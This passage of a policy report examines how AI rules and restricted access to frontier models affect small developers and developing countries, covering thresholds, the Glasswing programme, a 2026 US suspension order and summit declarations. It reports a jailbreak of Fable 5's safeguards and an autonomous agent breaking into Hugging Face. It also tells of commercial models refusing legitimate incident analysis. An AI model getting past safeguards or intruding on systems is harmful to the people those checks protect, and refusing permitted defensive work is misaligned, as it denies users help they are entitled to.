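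Legislators can keep thresholds up to date by requiring regular reviews. The European Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ figure when technology makes this necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The state's law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the department to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

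The department can only recommend changes, so smaller developers would have to wait for the legislature to act. During a two-year delay, a developer that quadruples its compute every year would increase it 16-fold. An automatic rule, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, would respond faster. But a developer would then have to guess how much training compute its rivals were using, because companies often keep this secret.

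A revenue test protects small companies even when the compute threshold is out of date. According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act instead defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered some distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

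Revenue is easier to check than spending on compute, but it is a worse indicator of danger. A laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and earn only $50 million from customers. California and New York would require a short report from it but no safety framework. Because the revenue of related companies also counts, the laboratory would need a framework if Google controlled it, but probably not if Google held only a small stake.

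The revenue threshold also creates a jump in costs. If the duties of a large developer cost $10 million a year, a company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would have to spend about 2% of its revenue on compliance. It would be unlikely to turn down customers to avoid that cost, but a company near a much lower threshold might. Duties that grew with revenue or with the model's abilities would reduce the jump but make the law more complicated.

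California's legislature exempted some developers to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need more legislation. If the state provides the money, the law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI chips.

Ball proposes regulating companies instead of models. Private bodies licensed and overseen by the government would certify developers that volunteered for inspection. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Competition among the private bodies might make certification cheaper. But start-ups that could not afford it would still be exposed to these lawsuits, so even a voluntary scheme could give large companies a new advantage.

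### Developers who adapt other companies' models

Most AI developers never train a large model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call anyone who modifies another company's model, for instance by fine-tuning it for use in hospitals, a "downstream" developer, and the model's original developer "upstream". Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations. They can make a model more dangerous by increasing its capabilities or damaging its safeguards, sometimes by accident.

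In one of the three policies Williams and colleagues compare, governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for new dangerous abilities. This would make the people who changed the model responsible for testing it. But there are many of them, they often know too little about the original model to test it well, and regulation tends to burden smaller companies more.

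Governments could instead make upstream developers responsible for limiting dangerous modifications. That would place the cost on companies better able to bear it, but it could still hurt smaller ones indirectly. An upstream developer that feared punishment might forbid fine-tuning altogether, and a Kenyan start-up could then lose the ability to adapt the model to Kiswahili even though no law prohibited it.

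The remaining option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify who is legally liable for harm. This costs small developers the least but may not be enough to control serious risks. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, giving upstream developers duties that cover downstream risks, and directly regulating only those downstream developers who can still raise the danger to an unacceptable level.

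Current laws mostly follow this approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. In the EU, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. It then has to document only its changes and the new training data.

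The one-third rule is oddly strict for people who adapt small models. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP costs at least $2.8 million in chip time, while a third of 10²³ FLOP costs about $28,000. A university could therefore become a provider by thoroughly retraining a small model, while a company that spent fifty times as much on a large one would not. If a developer adapting a model with systemic risk cannot know how much compute went into the original, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

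### A model in which weak rules backfire

Rules on downstream developers can affect how much safety work upstream developers do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this with a game between a general developer and a specialist who adapts its model. The general developer first brings the technology to safety level β₀. The specialist then raises it to β₁, and the two share the revenue, which increases with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, their profits are

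**general developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²**

**specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)².**

Here δ is the general developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The costs are quadratic, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. If either company expects to lose money, it withdraws and both earn nothing.

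One of the paper's examples sets *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1. The table works it through with the revenue split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Safety from the general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

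With no rule, each company contributes 0.25 to safety. When the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the general developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the specialist will make up the difference to stay in business. Final safety falls slightly, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. If the law instead sets suitable minimums for both companies, final safety doubles and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

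Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple form, if both companies receive some of the revenue, there is a weak minimum for the specialist alone that reduces safety. This minimum is below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it, since a higher one cannot reduce safety. They also prove that some pair of minimums makes both companies better off, which gives companies a reason to ask for regulation besides shutting out competitors.

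The results depend on the strong assumptions that customers pay more for safer products, that a single number measures safety, that the specialist cannot undo the general developer's work, and that nobody breaks the rules. The game also leaves out fixed compliance costs and competition from new companies, so it does not test whether regulation hurts small companies because they are small. The specialist loses because it moves second, and a large bank adapting a small laboratory's model would be in the same position.

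The model is still a useful warning for countries that mainly use foreign AI. Mangalwedhe advises India to make rules binding for uses of AI but voluntary for AI models, which resembles the arrangement that can backfire. The danger is smaller if the upstream developer is American and sells worldwide, because it is unlikely to cut its safety work in response to one country's rule. Indian specialists might still have to fix faults that the American company could have fixed more cheaply.

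### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

The AI laws are too new to have measurable effects on competition. California's has been in force for less than a year, the EU began enforcing its duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, and New York's has not taken effect yet. The closest precedent whose effects have been measured is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

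Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative to other suppliers.

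Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The study measured how many websites used each supplier, not revenue or profit, so it cannot show how much money small suppliers lost.

Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed about 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Google lost less business than its competitors and gained market share. Websites with mainly non-European audiences also reduced their connections to suppliers, even where the law did not apply to them. This is direct evidence that a European rule can change business elsewhere.

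A larger effect appeared among apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of existing apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left may have had few users, but the fall in new apps is more concerning because some of the apps that were never released might have become popular.

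The GDPR is a limited guide to the effects of AI laws. It applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU, including very small ones, whereas the American AI laws exempt nearly everyone. It is more like the EU's high-risk rules, which can also apply to very small companies, such as one with five employees that builds a hiring system. On this evidence, a law that covers small companies can reduce their number, but a law that covers only a few very large companies should have a much smaller direct effect.

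Exempting small developers would not prevent all the effects seen after 2018. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, and they may have thought the large ones were safer to deal with. A hospital could similarly prefer a model from a company with an outside auditor, even if its smaller competitor had no legal duty to hire one. The White House accord might help its six signatories win customers in the same way. Low-cost certification for small developers would address this better than an exemption, because it would give them a credential to show the hospital.

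### Developers in developing countries

Few developers in developing countries outside China are likely to reach 10²⁶ FLOP soon, so the California and New York laws hardly affect them directly. But as the law firm Cooley notes, the EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. The European Commission counts a download as one way of doing so.

Four cases show how much depends on what a company in Nairobi sells and where:

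- If it adapts an American model to score loan applications in Kenya, none of these laws applies to it.
- If it sells the same service to a German bank for scoring individual borrowers, it has to meet the EU's rules for high-risk systems once they take effect.
- If it trains its own Kiswahili model with slightly more than 10²³ FLOP and releases it in the EU under a suitable free licence, it needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary.
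- If it charges European customers for access to that model, it also needs full documentation and a representative in the EU.

The representative's fee is a fixed cost that a competitor in Berlin does not pay. If the fee were €10,000 a year, it would equal 10% of €100,000 in European sales but only 0.1% of €10 million. A company with small European sales might reasonably decide to leave the market.

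The rules could affect companies that use covered models through higher prices, restrictions or delays. Prices would probably rise very little, since $10 million spread over even $5 billion in sales is 0.2%. Restrictions on fine-tuning could matter much more. Users may also benefit, because the EU requires providers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. A Kenyan company selling in Europe would gain from that information, and a provider might find it easier to publish one set of documents for everyone.

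There is little direct evidence on any of these effects in developing countries. The GDPR studies make some spillover plausible, but they looked at websites and apps, and a website can replace a supplier far more easily than a start-up can replace the model its product runs on.

Local copies of foreign laws could matter more than the foreign laws themselves, and their effect depends on which parts a government copies. A Kenyan law with California's thresholds would probably cover no Kenyan companies, whereas the costly licence in Kenya's draft bill would have applied to companies that could never afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

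## Who is held back when the strongest models are restricted

A licence like the one in Kenya's draft bill would hold back companies that want to build AI models. Many more organisations, such as banks, ministries and start-ups, only want to use one, so they care more about who gets the strongest models and when. Two American decisions in 2026, one by a company and one by the government, concerned access to Anthropic models that were unusually good at finding flaws in software.

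### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defend their own software and open-source software. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the model finds flaws in software. Given a program and a short instruction, it reads the code, looks for places where the program might fail, and tests them. It then reports any flaw along with a working exploit, which is code that attacks the program through that flaw. The same work could take a skilled person weeks. On a US government test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, scored 21.4.

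The twelve launch partners were all based in the United States and included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access in April. The best argument for choosing these launch partners is that they make operating systems, browsers and network equipment that people use everywhere. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Nairobi is safer as soon as it installs the update.

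Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project once they met its security requirements. Many run power, water, healthcare or communications systems. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries. India is the only developing country on that list.

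Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing access by this measure is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it favours large countries and multinational suppliers. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even an attack that stopped every bank in the country would probably affect fewer than 100 million.

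Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools. It also expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Glasswing therefore offered a temporary head start, which was shorter for organisations that joined late.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

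Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

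The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order did little to hinder a determined attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim.

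| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Twelve American launch partners and over 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and a few partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Everyone loses Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but some partners keep Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations have Mythos 5 again |
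| 1 July | Users worldwide get Fable 5 back |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency has Mythos 5 |

The interruption was brief for ordinary users, who had had Fable 5 for only three days and got it back in less than three weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary confirmed the restrictions had been relaxed. The model returned with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

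Access to Mythos was more unequal. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial-security company, kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The government allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune. American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got it first, DW reported.

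In early June, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to use Mythos but did not yet have access because the EU still had to arrange security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. After the order, ENISA learned that it would not get access.

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners on 1 September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, but ENISA did not yet have it. India's CERT-In also waited months for access.

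Chinese and Russian companies, the usual targets of American technology controls, had little to lose because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Apart from Anthropic's American customers, the order mainly affected people and organisations in countries the US government had no dispute with.

### How Europe and rival developers reacted

European institutions had been pressing Anthropic for access since the spring. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would use its new enforcement powers from August to obtain Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 7 July the Commission published a plan for a coordinated response to AI's effects on cybersecurity (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

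Even before the June order, the delay over ENISA had also prompted the French bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral to start developing a European alternative, according to The Next Web. Few developing countries have a company that could attempt this, or a market large enough to make Anthropic negotiate.

OpenAI benefited from Anthropic's difficulties. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-5.6-Cyber model before Anthropic provided Mythos 5. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Competition between American companies thus made Europe less dependent on Anthropic, but it would not have helped if Washington had applied the same order to both companies.

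Amazon, Microsoft and Google worked with Anthropic on a common way to judge jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. Their draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would have scored low on how much it adds to existing tools, because other models could do the same work.

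Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair legal process, but that this order had not followed one. A customer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Gomes predicts this displacement for restrictions on open-weight models, but three weeks was too short to show whether it would happen here.

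### Mosk's study of Glasswing

Glasswing makes it possible to measure what early access did for the companies that had it. Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used public records of software flaws to do this. A disclosed flaw normally receives a standard identifier and a record of whose product it affects and how serious it is. Other catalogues record when attackers first exploited it.

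Mosk collected about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The study mainly compares 13 companies and organisations with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch. It assumes that without Glasswing both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate.

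Mosk compared the Glasswing group with 26 large non-Chinese firms only until May, because many firms outside China may have joined in June. Adding Russian firms to the Chinese group barely changed the results, as they had only ten recorded flaws between them in the period studied.

| Outcome for the Glasswing group | Compared with | Change after access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 120% |
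| High-impact flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 150% |
| Flaws disclosed | 26 large non-Chinese firms | Up about 40% |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Chinese firms | Down about two thirds |
| Share of flaws exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | Down about two thirds |
| Number of flaws exploited | 26 large non-Chinese firms | No detectable change |

The rise relative to Chinese firms was about 36 disclosures per company per month, from an average of 29. Several checks support the view that Mythos caused much of it. The two groups' trends did not clearly differ before the launch, and repeating the calculation with a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect. The number of flaws that companies found in their own products rose from about four a month to 32. The typical time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from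 75 days to 22, which suggests that the companies were not publishing a backlog.

Repairs kept pace with the flaws companies disclosed. But Glasswing partners told Anthropic they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Companies may therefore have been finding flaws much faster than they could fix them.

The share exploited could have fallen without any attacks being prevented. Before the launch, the 13 companies disclosed about 377 flaws a month (13 × 29), of which attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, or 1.7%. If disclosures rose by 120% to about 830 and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would drop to 0.8%. Mosk finds roughly this pattern, in which the companies disclosed many flaws that attackers were not using and the number that attackers did use stayed about the same.

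This is still reassuring, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. The extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, yet there was no sign that attackers exploited them. However, the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks. Mosk describes the decline in the share exploited as "suggestive rather than established".

The estimate also depends on the comparison group. The Chinese firms are smaller than those in the Glasswing group, and Chinese law makes them report flaws to the government within two days and limits what they can share abroad. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened these rules around the launch and found none. The 26 other large firms are more similar to the Glasswing group, but the comparison with them covers only about two months of access. The true effect could be well below 120%, or the 40%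 could be low because the programme had only just begun.

Independent researchers had no access to Mythos either. Many earn money by finding flaws in other companies' products, and Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them, and about two and a half times as many as before in the products of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the fall may be the continuation of an earlier decline. But if researchers moved because Mythos had made their usual work less rewarding, the model indirectly gave some protection to companies without access to it.

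The study supports both sides of the argument over early access. It shows that a small group of defenders can find and repair many serious flaws before the public gets a comparable model, which supports restricted release. It also shows that the companies a developer chooses can improve their products much faster than the ones it excludes, which supports the critics. Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control, although a private company set the terms.

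The study does not measure the effect on companies in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. It also counts repairs that companies published, whether or not customers installed them, and a clinic that never updates its computers does not benefit from those repairs.

### Commey's model of withholding

Restricting a model may slow attackers more than defenders, or the reverse, depending on what each can use instead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this question. People who cannot get a restricted AI model might steal it, buy access through an intermediary, train another model on its answers or wait for a similar foreign release.

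Commey treats the wait for an adequate substitute as random. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the developer released the model at once, the group would have it for certain. Release therefore makes a difference only in the cases where the group would otherwise still have nothing. If *q* is how much the model would add to the group's abilities, the expected gain from immediate release is

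**added capability after *t* years = *q* × e^(−λ*t*).**

In Commey's example, capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years on average. Defenders spread across many organisations have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years on average. Casual misusers, who would use a public model but not look for a substitute, have a rate near zero.

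| Time since the decision | Added to capable adversaries | Added to defenders | Added to casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | almost *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | almost *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | almost *q* |

On these assumptions, immediate release helps defenders more than capable adversaries, because the adversaries would have found a substitute sooner than defenders would. This makes precise the complaint that restrictions hold back the wrong people. But release helps casual misusers most, since a restriction might stop them almost entirely.

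The result also reverses if defenders are quicker. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82*q* to the adversaries after a year and 0.22*q* to the defenders. Nobody has measured the real rates, and Commey presents all the values as illustrations.

### Why the ranking of policies stays open

Whether release is a good idea depends on how much capability each group gains and how much good or harm the group does with each unit. Suppose that after one year a unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when capable adversaries have it, and that casual misusers do a tenth as much harm with it. With *q* equal to 1 for everyone, release prevents slightly more harm (0.50 units) than it causes (0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49). If casual misusers do a fifth as much harm, release causes 0.59 units and is worse than restriction.

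Several factors could change the calculation again. Nobody can recall published weights, so an early mistake might keep doing harm for years. But a restriction may give up benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy, competition and local control. Built-in safeguards may still deter casual misusers, even though experts can remove them.

Commey compares four policies using 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The table shows how often each policy came out best.

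| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish the weights | 31.3% |
| Keep the model under the developer's control | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, permanent control was best in 32.3% of cases, nearly level with immediate release with safeguards at 33.4%. With a narrower range, it was best in only 7.7%, so someone could justify either policy by choosing the range.

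The model also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, but one open-weight release can reach attackers and defenders on the same day. The difference between them then depends on who can use the released system first. Commey allows for this in an extension of the model. There, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first period only if defenders are quicker to use the published system than capable adversaries are.

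### A bank and a ministry

A bank in Nairobi might run Windows, a banking package from a foreign supplier and a mobile app that its own engineers wrote. Restricted access affects each differently.

Microsoft had Mythos Preview from April, so the bank could benefit from better Windows security without using the model. It would need staff to check more updates and install them promptly. The number of Glasswing companies' flaws with published exploit code also rose by about two thirds, so a bank that was slow to update might be exposed to more ready-made attacks. Mosk found no rise in exploitation in the first three months, but the data do not show how the customers slowest to update fared.

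The banking package is safer only if its supplier has access to a good model. Giving one supplier access could protect banks in dozens of countries and would be far simpler than vetting every bank. Anthropic has followed a similar logic, and many of the partners it added in June supply software that other organisations depend on.

The mobile app is the hardest case because nobody outside the bank has much reason to check it. The bank could offer rewards to independent researchers, or its engineers could use the best model available to them. Being outside Glasswing is a real disadvantage for this part of the bank's work.

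A restriction aimed at China may also leave a Kenyan ministry with less secure network equipment if the ministry chose Huawei because it was cheaper. Huawei could not use Mythos, and it was among the Chinese firms whose disclosures fell behind.

Open-weight substitutes could narrow the disadvantage. Commey cites July 2026 findings from the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models could also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

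To rent such a model, the bank would have to send its code to another company, which its security rules might forbid. Running one locally can be far more expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which means eight servers at about $400,000 each, or about $3.2 million before electricity and staff. A smaller model would cost less but might miss flaws that an attacker's model could find.

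Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused requests containing real attack code. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, which also kept the evidence in-house. A bank with access only to Fable 5 could meet similar refusals, while a bank with Mythos 5 would face fewer safeguards.

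### Speed of deployment

Early access protects an organisation only if it finds and repairs its flaws before attackers get a similar model. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. If μ is the rate at which a defender puts protection in place, λ is the rate at which capable adversaries find a substitute, and the early-access period lasts τ years, then

**chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).**

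The table applies it to a six-month period, the low end of Anthropic's estimate of its lead, with λ at 0.95. The fast organisation takes about five months on average to put protection in place, as in Commey's main example, and the slow one takes two years. The last column assumes that access arrives three months late, as it did for ENISA, but the period still ends on the original date.

| Organisation | Access from the start | Access three months late |
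|---|---|---|
| Fast (μ = 2.5) | 60% | 33% |
| Slow (μ = 0.5) | 18% | 8% |

Getting access three months late roughly halves the chance of success for both organisations, but the slow one does worse with access from the start than the fast one does with late access. A ministry without engineers would gain more from becoming fast than from joining the first group of partners, although it would do best with both.

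These numbers are also illustrations, because nobody has published how long banks or ministries in developing countries take to turn access into working protection. Commey lists this delay among six things that anyone deciding on a release would need to measure. The others include how soon capable attackers and ordinary defenders can get substitutes, how much harm casual misusers would do, and how often safeguards block legitimate work. A Kenyan regulator could collect some of this information by recording how long banks take to install important updates and how often AI providers refuse their requests.

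### Graduated access

The June order treated a criminal and a hospital engineer alike if both were foreign. Graduated access would instead depend on the danger of the model and the purpose of the user's work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes one version, which sorts AI systems into three tiers, run by public bodies instead of developers.

| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Published weights |
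|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training with deliberately limited models | Almost anyone, without registration | Yes |
| Exploration | Research, business and software development | Users who accept checks that tighten as the model becomes more capable | Sometimes |
| Frontier | The most capable models and the most serious uses | Vetted organisations, with records of their use | No |

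A system's tier depends on its capability, its ability to act without supervision, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest applies, so a developer could not put a powerful hacking model in the learning tier by advertising it for classrooms.

This has advantages over both a blanket ban and full release. A teacher could download a small model without asking permission, so concern about frontier models would not stop harmless uses. A bank in Nairobi could apply for a model like Mythos on the same grounds as a bank in New York. The provider could withdraw access from anyone who misused the model.

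Developers already offer simple forms of graduated access. Anthropic offers Fable to the public and Mythos to selected defenders. In June it said it would expand a Cyber Verification Program to give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for particular defensive tasks. OpenAI offers less restricted versions of its models to vetted security professionals. Toh and Jain would move decisions about access from developers to national AI safety institutes, with an international body setting common standards.

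That would address The Next Web's complaint that a private company decides who gets a tool important to national security. But it could leave out developing countries again, since few have such an institute. Kenya's would need more staff to process applications from banks, hospitals and power companies. Accepting certificates from a neighbour or a regional body would help countries without an institute.

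Vetting has fixed costs as well. If each application cost $50,000 in legal work and security improvements, forty Kenyan banks would spend $2 million in total. A shared security centre could pay once, use the model on behalf of all forty and have enough work for a few specialists. But it would hold details of every bank's weaknesses, so a break-in there could be worse than one at any single bank.

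The harder problem is that a certificate issued in Nairobi would not bind the US government. The US order stopped ENISA from getting access even though it is a public agency in an allied bloc and the developer had invited it. Graduated access would be dependable abroad only if the US government recognised the tiers in its export rules. It could, for example, promise vetted foreign defenders notice before a suspension, or let them keep an older model, as Cisco did. Otherwise a foreign bank might reasonably prefer a weaker model that it could run itself.

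The frontier tier can also restrict access only until a published open-weight model can do the same job, which may be within four to seven months. Toh and Jain would ban the publication of frontier weights, but unless every country with a leading developer agreed to the ban, graduated access would mainly determine who gets frontier capabilities first.

Commey suggests two additions for emergencies such as the one at Hugging Face. Critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own systems, or providers could temporarily relax safeguards for identified staff working on a particular incident. The provider would record what those staff did and review the records afterwards. A national cybersecurity agency might be able to share a vetted model among several ministries, but relaxing safeguards would still depend on a foreign company answering quickly.

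Commey also recommends tying early-access periods to results, such as tested repairs and help for organisations that could not otherwise protect themselves. A developer would then have to check whether banks and hospitals outside the first group had installed the repairs, not just count the flaws its partners had found.

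## Whether including more countries weakens safety commitments

Governments would have to agree on any tiers of access that work across borders, and agreement is harder to reach among 190 governments than among ten. If most newcomers to the talks care more about obtaining AI than about limiting it, larger meetings may also produce weaker safety commitments. Governments that want both strong safety rules and wide participation would then have to choose between them.

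The AI summits are the best available test. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and issued a joint text each time. Between the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, the number of countries rose from 28 to 87 and warnings about severe harm disappeared.

### The summit texts

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries included China and the United States, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The declaration also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity.

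The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the separate texts that leaders and ministers signed at the summit. The leaders of ten rich countries and the EU signed a general declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a much more specific statement, naming abilities that could make a model severely dangerous, such as evading human oversight or giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

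The first priority in the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) was making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. Signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but mentioned risk only once, when they promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". Nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and India, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest.

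The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi does not contain the word "risk". Its signatories agreed that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important and recognised voluntary measures led by industry. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia endorsed the declaration.

| Text | Countries, besides the EU | African countries | Severe risks | Access |
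|---|---|---|---|---|
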